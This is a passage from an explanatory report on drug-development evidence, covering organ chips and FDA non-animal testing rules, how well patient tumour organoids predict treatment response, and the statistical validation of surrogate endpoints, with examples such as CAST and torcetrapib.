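Validating a chip or organoid is even harder when researchers have only animal results to compare it with. In Monticello's data, only 43% of toxic findings in animals matched toxicity in people. A test that predicted human toxicity perfectly would therefore disagree with most of the toxic findings in animals, and researchers who treated the animal results as correct would judge it insensitive. They would also rate a chip as perfect if it reproduced every error in those results. Human results are a better standard, but they exist mainly for drugs that did well enough in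 animals to be tested in people.

Chips with animal cells partly get around this problem. Researchers can give the same drug to rat cells in a chip and to live rats, even if it is too toxic to give to people. If the chip predicts what happens in rats, dogs and monkeys, that is some reason to trust the same design with human cells. Negi and colleagues' experiment was a small step towards this kind of testing.

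### What US regulators have changed

In December 2022, Congress recognised non-animal methods as a possible source of the evidence companies need before starting human trials. In April 2025, the FDA published a roadmap for reducing animal tests of drug safety, with antibodies as an early priority. Nexithon Technologies' *FDA Renamed 'Animal' Out of the Rulebook. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) cites FDA figures that a typical antibody programme uses 144 non-human primates, at up to $50,000 each. The roadmap did not itself change any regulation, but the FDA has since drafted guidance that would reduce or end routine six-month primate studies for some antibodies.

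In March 2026, the FDA issued draft guidance on new approach methodologies (NAMs), its term for chips, organoids, computer models and similar methods. According to the National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026), it asks developers to consider four things:

- the decision that the method will support
- whether the method reproduces the human biology that matters for that decision
- whether its results are reliable and reproducible
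- whether it performs well enough for its intended role

Companies may submit data from methods that lack formal validation, and the FDA will weigh them with the other evidence. Officials said in Fierce Biotech's *FDA, NIH pledge more flexibility and $150M investment for animal testing alternatives* that animal tests would not disappear entirely and that the agency had no plans to reward companies for using new approach methodologies (NAMs), for example with faster reviews. On the same day, the NIH announced $150 million in awards for developing these methods, in addition to an $87 million organoid centre.

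On 21 September 2026, the FDA (2026) announced a rule that replaces "animal tests" and "animal studies" in its drug regulations with "nonclinical tests" and "nonclinical studies". The old wording could suggest that only animal tests were acceptable. The new definition covers cell-based tests, organ chips and computer models as well as animal tests. The rule does not ban animal studies, change the standard of evidence or impose new requirements on companies.

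The rule is due to take effect on 4 February 2027, and the public can comment on it until 7 December 2026. If the FDA receives significant adverse comments, it will withdraw the rule and start again under the slower, ordinary procedure. The campaign group Rise for Animals, in *FDA Wants to Drop “Animal” from Its Rules. Let's Lock It In* (2026), calls the change of wording only a beginning.

Along with the rule, the FDA launched a database of 25 examples of NAMs from its published drug reviews. The National Law Review points out that listing a method does not approve it for general use, because the FDA's conclusion may depend on the particular product and the other data in the application. Emulate's liver chip entered an FDA qualification programme in September 2024, and Nexithon Technologies reports that a decision was still pending in October 2026.

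### Is replacement running ahead of the evidence?

An FDA official told reporters in March that data from new approach methodologies (NAMs), which include organ chips and organoids, "can be much more predictive" than animal data. But the main study of the liver chip included only five safe drugs and no drugs that animal tests had correctly rejected. Animal tests can also reveal unexpected harm in any organ, while a liver chip can reveal only harm to the liver. The FDA acknowledges that animal studies may remain important when a drug's toxicity depends on interactions between organs.

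Supporters of the new methods can reply that animal tests never had to meet the standard that chips now face. Regulators relied on animal tests for decades before anyone had good estimates of their sensitivity and specificity, and the current estimates are not impressive. This is a good argument against treating animal results as the standard of truth or demanding near-perfection from a chip. To show that chips are better than animals, researchers would still have to test the same drugs in both, including some that fail animal tests.

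Until organ chips and organoids predict drug effects better than animals do, companies could start by replacing the animal tests that provide the least information. A monkey study of another antibody against a well-understood target may add little, and an FDA official told Fierce Biotech that the agency is already more flexible in such cases. But when a drug acts on an unfamiliar target, nobody knows which organ it might harm, so researchers can't be sure which chips to use.

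## Can organoids grown from a patient's tumour show which treatment will work?

Organoids grown from a patient's cancer are used for a narrower task than organ chips, which is to predict how one tumour will respond to a few drugs. For standard chemotherapy, these predictions match patients' responses fairly well. There is much less evidence that patients do better when doctors use organoids to choose the drug.

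### From biopsy to prediction

A doctor removes a piece of the tumour with a needle or during surgery. Researchers break it up, embed the cells in a gel and feed them growth factors. If the cells survive, they multiply into small balls of cancer cells. The researchers divide these among many wells, add each drug at several concentrations and wait, often for about a week.

Researchers then measure how many cells are still alive, usually with a chemical that glows in proportion to the cells' energy supply. The results form a curve, which they reduce to a single number, such as the drug concentration that halves the number of living cells. Some laboratories also correct for how fast the organoids grow without the drug.

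Finally, researchers need a cut-off below which they call a tumour sensitive. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Patient‐derived tumor organoids exhibit high predictive accuracy and clinical promise across cancers*, reviewed 54 studies and found no agreed standard. Some laboratories use the median of their own samples, which would classify half of the tumours as sensitive even if the drug helped nobody. Others pick the cut-off that best separates patients who responded from those who didn't. As with the liver chip, this can make the test look more accurate than it is unless they check the cut-off on new patients. Only one study compared its results with the peak concentration of the drug in patients' blood.

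### Agreement with patients' responses

Vlachogiannis, Hedayat and colleagues (2018) drew attention to the method with *Patient-derived organoids model treatment response of metastatic gastrointestinal cancers*. They took 110 biopsies from 71 patients with advanced cancers, mostly of the bowel or stomach, and made 21 comparisons between an organoid's response to a drug and the patient's. They reported that the organoids correctly predicted all 7 responses (a sensitivity of 100%) and 13 of 14 failures (a specificity of 93%). With so few comparisons, the 95% confidence intervals are 59% to 100% for sensitivity and 66% to almost 100% for specificity. Some patients also supplied several organoids, so the comparisons may not all be independent.

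In one case, an organoid predicted a patient's response to the drug cetuximab better than genetic tests did. The tumour had none of the mutations that usually make cetuximab useless, and it had extra copies of the gene for the protein that the drug blocks. But the organoid kept growing when researchers added the drug, and the patient's cancer was resistant too.

In *Patient-derived organoids can predict response to chemotherapy in metastatic colorectal cancer patients* (2019), Salo Ooft and colleagues at the Netherlands Cancer Institute found that the accuracy of organoid tests depended on the drug. The tests correctly predicted the response of the biopsied tumour in more than 80% of patients treated with irinotecan-based chemotherapy, and did not misclassify anyone who benefited from it as a non-responder. They failed to predict the outcome of treatment with 5-fluorouracil combined with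 oxaliplatin.

The way the researchers ran the test may have caused that failure. Another Dutch group compared several versions of the test, for example with and without an antioxidant in the culture liquid. Smabers, Wensink and colleagues (2025) then ran a larger study, *Patient-derived organoids predict treatment response in metastatic colorectal cancer*. They took biopsies before patients started a new treatment and tested seven drugs. According to *Global research trends and hotspots of colorectal cancer organoids*, a 2026 review, the study enrolled 232 patients and about half of the cultures grew. For 5-fluorouracil with oxaliplatin, the positive predictive value was 78% and the negative predictive value was 80%.

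Li and colleagues pooled 31 studies of various cancers and found that organoids predicted patients' responses to treatment with a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 79%. But the 54 studies in their full review had a median of only 13 patients, and organoids often predicted less accurately in the larger studies. In a study of 148 bowel cancer patients, for example, sensitivity and specificity were both about 75%.

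### Choosing treatment by organoid

In all the studies above, researchers compared organoids with treatments that doctors had chosen in the usual way. *Prospective experimental treatment of colorectal cancer patients based on organoid drug responses* (Ooft, Weeber and colleagues, 2021) reports the SENSOR trial, in which researchers used the organoids to choose the treatment. They took a biopsy before each patient's last round of standard treatment, so they could test eight other drugs on the organoids during that treatment. If the cancer then progressed, they offered a drug that had clearly worked in the organoids.

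A Danish trial, *Precision medicine applied to metastatic colorectal cancer using tumor-derived organoids*, later tried a similar approach with drugs that had already shown activity in phase II or III trials. Both trials lost many patients along the way:

| | SENSOR | Danish trial |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 61 | 90 |
| Eligible (SENSOR) or biopsy processed (Danish trial) | 54 | 82 |
| Organoids pointed to at least one drug | 19 | 44 |
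| Treated | 6 | 34 |
| Result | No responses | 17 alive without progression at two months |

In SENSOR, the researchers grew 31 cultures and tested 25. Three patients received vistusertib and three received capivasertib, both experimental drugs at the time. None of their tumours shrank enough to count as a response. Li and colleagues report that two patients were stable at first, but the cancer progressed in all six. Su, Olsen and colleagues (2023) report in *The Efficacy of Using Patient-Derived Organoids to Predict Treatment Response* that organoids from repeat biopsies taken just before treatment were still sensitive, so the tumours had probably not become resistant during the wait.

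Six patients are too few to show that the method is useless. Ooft and colleagues were aiming for a response rate of at least 20%, and at that rate six patients in a row would fail to respond about a quarter of the time. But if the organoids' recommendations had been right 88% of the time, the positive predictive value in Vlachogiannis's study, six failures in a row would have been almost impossible. (The comparison isn't exact, because that study seems to have counted some stable tumours as successes.)

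One likely reason for the difference is that standard chemotherapy helps a fair share of patients, while an experimental drug may help very few. With the sensitivity and specificity that Li and colleagues found, 81% of positive results would be right for a drug that works in half of patients, but only 19% would be right for a drug that works in 5%.

Testing several drugs makes a false positive even more likely. If none of eight drugs would help a patient, a test with 79% specificity would wrongly predict a response to at least one about 85% of the time, assuming its errors are independent from drug to drug. In SENSOR, 19 of the 25 tested organoids (76%) responded to at least one drug, so many of those results could have been false positives.

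Organoid results can also correlate with survival without helping doctors choose a drug. If some tumours are sensitive to almost every drug and others to almost none, organoids would show which patients are likely to do well, but switching drugs would make little difference. To find out whether organoids improve the choice of drug, researchers have to randomly assign patients to organoid-guided or ordinary treatment.

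### Trials of organoid-guided treatment

The Danish trial had no control group. *Precision medicine applied to metastatic colorectal cancer using tumor-derived organoids* reports that half of the treated patients were alive without progression at two months, above the researchers' preset target of 31%. But *Clinical Translation of Patient‐Derived Organoids*, a 2026 review, notes that treatment began a median of 52 days after enrolment and that 10 patients deteriorated or died before they could start. Patients still well enough for treatment after that wait may have had slower-growing cancers, which would make them more likely to reach two months without progression on any drug. Of all 90 people who enrolled, 19% received an organoid-guided drug and reached the two-month goal.

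In the RASTRIC trial, researchers used organoids to find a single drug combination for patients with RAS-mutated bowel cancer as a group. *From organoids to patients*, the investigators' own account, reports no tumour responses among 33 patients, although nine had stable disease. The researchers stopped the trial early.

Results look better in a breast cancer study cited by Li and colleagues. Patients on organoid-guided treatment went a median of 11 months without progression, compared with 5 months for patients whose doctors chose the treatment. This comparison did not adjust for differences between the two groups, and patients whose tumours grow in culture may differ from other patients.

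In pancreatic cancer, the PASS-01 trial randomly assigned patients to one of two first treatments. Doctors could then use organoid and genetic results to choose the second. According to the patient organisation Let's Win Pancreatic Cancer, median survival was 5.4 months with a guided second treatment and 4.4 months with standard chemotherapy. The researchers did not assign the second treatment at random, so the extra month may not be due to the guidance.

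The best randomised result comes from ChemoID, a related test that exposes a patient's living tumour cells to drugs without growing organoids. Researchers randomly assigned women with ovarian cancer that had stopped responding to platinum drugs to treatment guided by ChemoID or treatment chosen by their doctors. Both groups' treatments came from the same list of 13 regimens. The University of Cincinnati's *Platform-predicted treatments improve outcomes for platinum-resistant ovarian cancer* (2025) reports that 50% of the ChemoID group responded, compared with 5% of the other group. The trial's published abstract gives the ChemoID response rate as 55%, and reports a median time without progression of 11 months in that group and 3 months in the other.

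This is strong evidence that testing a patient's cells can improve treatment, but such a large effect needs confirmation. An effect of this size implies that many of these women had tumours sensitive to a regimen on the list, and that their doctors almost always chose a different one. The result also doesn't show that organoids would do as well, because the two tests use different cells and cut-offs.

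Li and colleagues found no published large randomised trial of organoid-guided treatment. Of the 97 organoid trials they found in a public registry, nine were randomised comparisons of guided and conventional treatment, and only one of the 97 was listed as complete by June 2026. One of the larger randomised trials, run by Sun Yat-sen University in China, plans to enrol 302 people with breast cancer that has resisted earlier treatment, according to FindATrial's *Personalized treatment using patient-derived organoids for breast cancer*. A smaller trial at a Norwegian hospital has been recruiting since May 2025. It will test whether doctors can feasibly use organoids to choose between oxaliplatin and irinotecan for 148 bowel cancer patients, according to its entry in the European trials register, CTIS's *COSENSE-1*.

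### Why organoids can mislead

Published accuracy figures cover only the tumours that grew in culture. Across the studies in Li's review, the success rate for growing cultures ranged from 31% to 100%. Vlachogiannis and colleagues found that biopsies containing more tumour cells were much more likely to grow. Patients whose tumours fail to grow get no prediction, and if those tumours also respond differently to drugs, the accuracy figures don't apply to them.

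A single biopsy may also misrepresent the rest of the cancer. One of Vlachogiannis's patients had two tumours in the liver. One stayed stable on the drug TAS-102 while the other grew rapidly. It took about eight times as much of the drug to slow the growth of organoids from the growing tumour as those from the stable one. The organoids matched both tumours' responses, but a doctor who had sampled only the stable tumour might have expected the drug to control the whole cancer.

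Most tumour organoids lack the blood vessels, immune cells and connective tissue of a real tumour. Regorafenib, which works mainly by attacking a tumour's blood vessels, had no effect on Vlachogiannis's organoids, even though some patients benefited from it. When the researchers implanted organoids in mice, the organoids acquired blood vessels and the drug's effects matched those in the patients. To test immunotherapy, which acts through immune cells, some laboratories now add a patient's immune cells to the culture.

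A drug concentration that kills cancer cells in a dish may be impossible to reach in a patient. In RASTRIC, raising the dose of lapatinib, one of the three drugs, did not raise its level in the blood proportionately. Three-quarters of patients developed diarrhoea, and the researchers also suspected that diarrhoea medicine or bowel surgery made some patients absorb another of the drugs poorly.

Faster tests would help patients who can't wait. *Immunomodulatory Natural Products in Cancer Organoid-Immune Co-Cultures* describes a method for ovarian cancer that gives results in six days and succeeds for more than 90% of samples, and another for bowel and lung cancers that takes 14 days. Faster results would not have helped the six patients treated in SENSOR, though, because they had their results in time and still didn't respond.

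Cystic fibrosis avoids many of these problems because every cell in a patient carries the same faulty gene. *Integration of biological avatars and digital twins for “ex vivo clinical trials”* reports that organoids grown from patients' rectal tissue accurately predicted how individual patients would respond to several drugs. They also predicted the failure of the drug ataluren before its phase III trial results were known. But so many drugs fail that one correct prediction of failure is not very surprising.

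### Ruling out a drug or finding one

*Organoid technology in cancer research*, a 2026 review, claims that drugs with no effect on an organoid are "almost universally ineffective in the patient". The larger studies don't support this. The table covers the five largest studies with enough data, using counts calculated from the percentages in Li's review.

| Comparisons | All who responded | Responded when organoid was sensitive | Responded when organoid was resistant |
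|---|---|---|---|
| 148, bowel cancer | 47% | 72% | 22% |
| 64, bowel cancer | 47% | 90% | 26% |
| 54, lung cancer | 48% | 84% | 17% |
| 39, bowel cancer | 38% | 91% | 18% |
| 37, breast cancer | 89% | 90% | 83% |

In the bowel and lung cancer studies, roughly a fifth of patients whose organoids were resistant to a treatment still responded to it. In the breast cancer study, patients responded at almost the same rate whether their organoids were sensitive or resistant, although only six organoids were resistant.

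In Drug Target Review's *Organoid drug testing predicts bowel cancer treatment response*, a researcher behind the study with 39 comparisons said that testing showed which therapies wouldn't work "with over 90 percent accuracy". That figure seems to be the specificity, since the organoids correctly predicted 23 of the 24 treatments that failed. But a doctor deciding whether to withhold a drug needs to know how often a prediction of failure is right (the negative predictive value), and 5 of the 28 treatments predicted to fail actually worked.

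For standard drugs, then, a positive result is about as reliable as a negative one. For drugs that seldom work, the data support using organoids to rule out treatments more than to find effective ones. Biology also gives reason to expect this, because a drug that kills cancer cells in a dish may not reach the tumour at a high enough dose, while one that fails in a dish is unlikely to kill them in the body unless it works through blood vessels or the immune system. But when a drug works in only 5% of patients, doctors learn little from a correct negative result, because they would already expect the drug to fail.

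Organoids are therefore most likely to help patients who still have several standard treatments to choose from. If a patient's organoid resists irinotecan, that could be a good reason to try oxaliplatin first, since the patient can still have irinotecan later. For someone with only one treatment left, a one-in-five chance that it will work despite the organoid's resistance may be worth taking.

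## What makes a surrogate endpoint valid?

Surrogate endpoints are measured in a trial's patients, so using them doesn't require extrapolating from mice or cells in a dish to people. They can still mislead, because a marker that predicts which patients will do well may not predict how a treatment will affect them. To validate a surrogate, researchers have to show that a treatment's effect on it predicts the treatment's effect on the clinical endpoint, which usually requires data from many long trials that have already finished.

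### Why good markers can be bad surrogates

A marker that correlates with an outcome is not necessarily a valid surrogate for it. As Fleming and DeMets (1996) put it in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, "a correlate does not a surrogate make". They described several causal relationships between a treatment, a marker and an outcome that can make the marker fail as a surrogate.

The marker may lie off the causal path, meaning that the disease changes the marker and separately harms the patient. A drug that corrects the marker then does nothing about the harm. Fleming gave an example in a talk recorded in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011). Pregnant women with HIV are more likely to infect their babies if they have few CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, but raising the count with a drug late in pregnancy does not reduce transmission.

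The disease may also harm patients by several routes, only one of which passes through the marker. A drug that blocks only that route will help patients less than its effect on the marker suggests, while a drug that works by another route can help them without changing the marker. In children with a rare immune disorder, for example, one drug cut serious infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on the proposed markers.

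Finally, the drug may affect the outcome through a mechanism unrelated to the disease, for example by damaging the heart. Fleming and DeMets thought this was usually the most plausible reason a surrogate fails. It is hard to guard against because researchers often don't know the mechanism exists.

A surrogate endpoint is safest to rely on when the disease has a single causal route and the drug's whole effect passes through the marker. Even then, a drug may change the marker too little or too briefly to help anyone.

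In *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) point out that a marker can also fail as a surrogate because doctors act on it. If doctors give effective extra treatment to patients whose marker stays bad, more patients on the weaker drug will receive it, so survival on the weaker drug may catch up with survival on the better one. The drugs' effects on the marker will then no longer predict their effects on survival, even if the marker lies on the only causal path.

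### The surrogate paradox

In the worst case, a drug improves the marker, patients with a better marker live longer, and the drug still increases deaths. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. The following example is invented.

In a hypothetical trial, 1,000 patients take a placebo and 1,000 take a drug. All the placebo patients have a bad marker, and 10% of them die. The drug clears the marker in 80% of patients. In earlier studies, 5% of patients with a clear marker died, so researchers expect 6% of the drug group to die. But the drug also damages the heart, which adds 5 percentage points to the risk of death for everyone who takes it, so 11% of the drug group die.

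| | Patients | Expected deaths | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo, bad marker | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) |
| Drug, clear marker | 800 | 40 (5%) | 80 (10%) |
| Drug, bad marker | 200 | 20 (10%) | 30 (15%) |
| Drug, total | 1,000 | 60 (6%) | 110 (11%) |

Within the drug group, patients whose marker cleared died a third less often than the others. A researcher who looked only at that group might conclude that clearing the marker saves lives and that the drug works. That comparison can't show the heart damage, because both sets of patients suffered it equally. Fleming described a similar pattern in a trial of an anaemia drug. Within each group, patients with more red blood cells died less often, but the higher-dose group had both more red blood cells and more deaths.

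### Prentice's criteria

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A marker is a surrogate if a test of whether the treatment affects the marker is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, set out his approach as four criteria:

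1. The treatment affects the clinical endpoint.
2. The treatment affects the surrogate.
3. The surrogate predicts the clinical endpoint.
4. Among patients with the same surrogate value, the treatment makes no further difference to the clinical endpoint.

The last criterion is the hardest to meet. It requires that P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S), where T is the clinical endpoint, S the surrogate and Z the treatment. This means that once we know a patient's marker, knowing which treatment the patient received doesn't help us predict the clinical outcome. The invented drug fails this test because, among patients with a bad marker, 15% died on the drug and only 10% on placebo.

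Researchers can rarely verify this criterion because they would have to prove that a difference doesn't exist. Small trials often find no significant difference even when one exists. If the invented trial had enrolled 500 patients per group instead of 1,000, the gap between 15% and 10% would not have been statistically significant, and a researcher might have wrongly concluded that the marker met the criterion.

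The comparison also loses the protection of randomisation, because researchers assign patients to treatments at random, but not to marker values. Patients whose marker stays bad on an effective drug may be sicker than untreated patients with the same marker, and could die more often for that reason alone. As *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains, adjusting for a surrogate is not equivalent to controlling it in an experiment.

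Hidden effects can also cancel out. If a drug has an unknown benefit and an unknown harm of equal size, the marker will seem to account for everything the drug does. Fleming points out that a trial can show only the net effect. The next drug might have the same effect on the marker and the same harm, but not the offsetting benefit.

### The proportion explained

Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, proposed measuring how much of a treatment's effect the surrogate accounts for. Researchers estimate the effect on the clinical endpoint twice, once as usual and once after adjusting for the surrogate. Then

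proportion explained = 1 − (adjusted effect / unadjusted effect)

If the effect disappears after adjustment, the surrogate explains 100% of it.

Freedman and colleagues tried this on a trial of a cholesterol-lowering drug in 3,806 men. Adjusting for cholesterol halved the drug's estimated effect on heart disease, but the 95% confidence interval for the share of the effect explained by cholesterol ran from 7% to 591%, which they considered too wide to be useful.

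They calculated that the unadjusted effect should be at least four times its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. In the cholesterol trial, it was just over twice its standard error. To reach four times with the same drug, the researchers would have needed about 13,000 men. Even then, if cholesterol explained the whole effect, the trial would have had only about a one-in-four chance of showing that cholesterol explained at least 75% of it.

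An interval that includes 591% also shows that this measure isn't really a proportion. For the invented drug, the unadjusted effect is 1 extra death per 100 patients and the adjusted effect is 5, so the marker "explains" −400% of the effect. If the heart damage caused only 2 extra deaths per 100, the drug would prevent 2 deaths per 100 overall, and the marker would explain 200%. These figures arise because the drug's direct effect opposes its effect through the marker, which is when researchers most need a reliable warning.

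### Conditions that rule out the paradox

A surrogate doesn't have to capture a drug's whole effect to show whether the drug helps or harms. According to *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026), Chen and colleagues worked out in 2007 when a good effect on a surrogate can go with a bad effect on the outcome, and later researchers have looked for conditions that exclude this. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three that are sufficient together:

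- Among patients on the same treatment, those with a better marker do at least as well.
- For any cut-off on the marker, at least as many treated as untreated patients are on the good side of it.
- Among patients with the same marker value, treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones.

We can compare the groups in two steps to see why these conditions are enough. The first step changes the untreated group's markers to match those of the treated group, but keeps the untreated death rate for each marker value. Under the first two conditions, this can't increase deaths, and in the invented example it lowers them from 100 to 60. The second step replaces the untreated death rates with the treated ones. The third condition prevents deaths from rising at this step, but the invented drug violates it, and deaths rise from 60 to 110.

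The second condition requires more than an increase in the number of patients with a good marker. Buyse and Molenberghs constructed an artificial trial in which the marker has three levels and fully captures the treatment's effect. The treatment moves patients from the middle level to both ends, tripling the number at one end from 50 to 150, but 280 of the 500 patients in each group have the outcome.

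VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, showed that the paradox can occur only if at least one of three things is true. The treatment may have a direct effect that opposes its effect through the surrogate. Some other factor, such as general health, may influence both the surrogate and the outcome. Or the treatment may improve the surrogate in people other than those who would benefit from that improvement. For example, clearing a marker might help patients on average but harm the few with a certain gene. A drug that cleared the marker only in those few would then harm them.

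A trial that records both the marker and deaths can provide evidence on the first three conditions, but by then it has already shown whether the drug saves lives. If researchers test a new drug by measuring only the marker, they have to assume that patients with a given marker value do no worse on the drug than off it. An undiscovered harm would make that assumption false.

### Comparing effects across trials

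A single trial gives one estimate of a drug's effect on the surrogate and one of its effect on the clinical endpoint. Researchers can divide one by the other, but they cannot know whether the ratio will be the same for the next drug. From 2000, Buyse and other statisticians therefore developed methods for comparing the two effects across many trials.

*Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics* (2026) describes the original method as having two stages. Researchers first estimate the treatment's effect on both endpoints in each trial, then examine how the two effects vary together. In its simplest form, the second stage fits a line:

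effect on clinical endpoint = a + b × effect on surrogate + error

The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in clinical effects between trials that the line explains. At an R² of 1, every trial falls on the line, and at 0 the surrogate doesn't help predict the clinical effect. When the trials test different treatments, R² is close to the square of r, the predictive validity in Scannell and Bosley's model, so an R² of 0.25 corresponds to an r of about 0.5.

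The association between treatment effects can be very different from the association among patients. Buyse and colleagues discuss women who receive drugs before breast cancer surgery. Some have a "pathological complete response", meaning that no invasive cancer remains in the tissue doctors remove. These women had less than half the rate of later relapse, progression or death of women without this response. But across 12 trials, the effects of treatments on this response accounted for only 3% of the variation in their effects on those later events. The treatments varied greatly between trials, which may have weakened the trial-level association, but the patient-level association is still not an acceptable substitute for it.

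The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the surrogate from which researchers can predict, with a chosen level of confidence, that a drug has some benefit on the clinical endpoint. R² doesn't provide this threshold. Suppose that in past trials, drugs reduced deaths by half as much as they reduced relapses, and that predictions for a new trial have a margin of 10 percentage points either way. If a new drug reduces relapses by 30%, its predicted reduction in deaths is 15%, with a range of 5% to 25%. If it reduces relapses by 14%, the range is −3% to 17%, so it might increase deaths. The threshold is a 20% reduction in relapses, because the range for deaths then starts at zero. The new trial's estimate of the effect on relapses is also uncertain, so the lower end of its confidence interval should exceed 20%. With a poor surrogate, the threshold may be higher than any drug could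 achieve.

### How many trials are enough?

No fixed number of trials is enough, because the uncertainty depends on how closely the trials follow the line. If the R² estimate is 0.64 (a correlation of 0.8), the standard formula for a correlation gives these 95% confidence intervals:

| Trials | Interval for R² |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.12–0.90 |
| 20 | 0.31–0.84 |
| 50 | 0.45–0.78 |

With 10 trials, the surrogate could be nearly useless or very good. Even these intervals are too narrow, because they leave out the error in each trial's results. That error can also make a surrogate look better than it is. If healthier patients end up in the treated group by chance, both endpoints will look better in that group, so small trials can show a strong trial-level association even if the treatments do nothing.

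The published estimates that Buyse and colleagues cite are similarly uncertain, except when the association is very strong or very weak:

| Surrogate and clinical endpoint | Trials | R² (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete response for event-free survival, breast cancer | 12 | 0.03 (0.00–0.25) |
| Disease-free survival for overall survival, HER2-positive breast cancer | 8 | 0.85 (0.67–1.00) |
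| Progression-free survival for overall survival, advanced bowel cancer, older trials | 10 | 0.98 (0.88–1.00) |
| Progression-free survival for overall survival, advanced bowel cancer, later analysis | 22 | 0.46 (0.24–0.68) |

About 10 trials can be enough to validate a nearly perfect surrogate, but a moderate one may need dozens. The trials also have to differ in how much their treatments affect the surrogate. Otherwise, researchers can't estimate how much the effect on the clinical outcome changes with the effect on the surrogate.

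When researchers have too few trials, they sometimes treat each hospital in a trial as a small trial of its own. *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Molenberghs, 2022) includes an example with 190 patients at 36 centres, each with 2 to 18 patients. Splitting a trial this way gives more data points, but they are noisy and all come from the same treatment, so they provide little evidence about other drugs.

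The bowel cancer estimates show that a surrogate can also lose its validity. In the older trials, patients had few effective treatments left once their cancer progressed, so delaying progression prolonged life almost in proportion. Buyse and colleagues suggest that the association weakened as doctors gained more effective treatments for use after progression. The intervals don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference, although the two analyses also covered different trials.

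A valid surrogate can save years. In HER2-positive breast cancer, it takes about 6 years for 20% of patients to relapse or die, but about 13 years for 20% to die. But Fleming warned that "surrogates tend to work best where you need them the least". Relapse is a good surrogate for death from colon cancer partly because it comes late in the disease, so using it saves less time than an early blood marker would.

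### Using a surrogate for a new class of drug

Prentice recognised that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. He pointed out that blood pressure might be a surrogate for heart disease when researchers compare blood pressure drugs, but is unlikely to be one when they compare cholesterol drugs. Freedman and colleagues would extend a validated surrogate to other treatments that act through the same pathway.

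A surrogate that works for older drugs may not be valid for a new drug that shares their pathway but also has effects of its own. The trials behind an R² estimate include the older drugs' side effects, so the regression line already allows for them. A drug with a new mechanism may have different side effects, and the older trials can't show how large they are. A high R² from 50 trials of one drug class therefore supports precise predictions for that class, but predictions for another class could be badly wrong.

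Evidence from several drug classes is more reassuring because it is less likely to depend on one set of side effects. But Fleming said blood lipids seemed to have this support until a drug with a new mechanism improved them and increased deaths. Ideally, he would validate each biomarker separately for each drug class.

Fitting a separate line for each treatment class leaves fewer trials for each estimate. *A Bayesian hierarchical meta-analytic method for modelling surrogate relationships* (2019) offers a compromise, a model that gives each class its own line but assumes that some or all of the lines are similar. The estimate for a class with only a few trials can then draw on data from the other classes. This makes the estimates more precise if the classes are alike, but a new class may have too few trials to show whether it resembles the others.

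The first drug in a class has no earlier trials from which to estimate a line. Researchers could still rely on the surrogate if they understood every route by which the disease and the drug affect patients, and a very capable agent might get closer to this than people have. Fleming considers complete understanding "almost impossible" for a complex chronic disease, so he relies on meta-analyses of trials that recorded the clinical endpoint.

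## Which surrogate endpoints held up, and which misled?

HIV viral load and bone mineral density have predicted the benefits of many different drugs. Doctors and companies backed some drugs because they suppressed irregular heartbeats or raised HDL cholesterol, but those drugs turned out to increase deaths. The FDA has accepted tumour shrinkage and amyloid removal as grounds for accelerated approval, and both have a mixed record.

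### Irregular heartbeats

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Patients with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors in the 1980s prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. It enrolled only patients who had already improved on the surrogate endpoint, meaning that one of the drugs had reduced their extra beats, and randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo.

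NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Irregular heartbeats killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo, according to *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989* (1991), so the drugs increased the kind of death doctors had hoped they would prevent. Non-fatal problems such as fainting and repeat heart attacks were equally common in both groups, so they would have given doctors little warning.

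Researchers kept testing a third drug, moricizine. In the first two weeks, 17 of 665 patients on it died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who took a placebo or nothing. Suppression of extra beats was also a poor predictor of which drugs help. Beta-blockers suppress extra beats less effectively than these three drugs, but they reduce deaths after a heart attack.

### HDL cholesterol

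People with more HDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks. Torcetrapib, a Pfizer drug, raises HDL by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL to other particles. In the ILLUMINATE trial, 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease took a statin with or without torcetrapib. After a year, the people taking torcetrapib had 72% more HDL than when they started and 25% less LDL, the cholesterol that clogs arteries.

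Pfizer stopped the trial early after an interim analysis found 82 deaths among patients taking torcetrapib and 51 among those not taking it, the medical news outlet MDedge reported. The final analysis showed that torcetrapib raised the risk of death by 58% and the risk of a major cardiovascular event by 25%.

The drug also raised blood pressure and the level of aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. Rader (2007) thought these off-target effects probably contributed to the harm. But HDL was also a poor surrogate for later CETP blockers that lacked these effects. Evacetrapib more than doubled HDL but had no effect on cardiovascular events in about 12,000 patients. Anacetrapib also doubled HDL and reduced major coronary events by 9% in about 30,000 patients, roughly what its effect on LDL would predict. Genetic studies also suggest that raising HDL does not in itself prevent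 heart attacks.

Even a well-supported surrogate can mislead. Many statin trials support LDL as a surrogate for heart disease, but in ILLUMINATE, a trial of torcetrapib, LDL fell substantially while heart attacks and deaths increased.

### Tumour shrinkage and delayed progression

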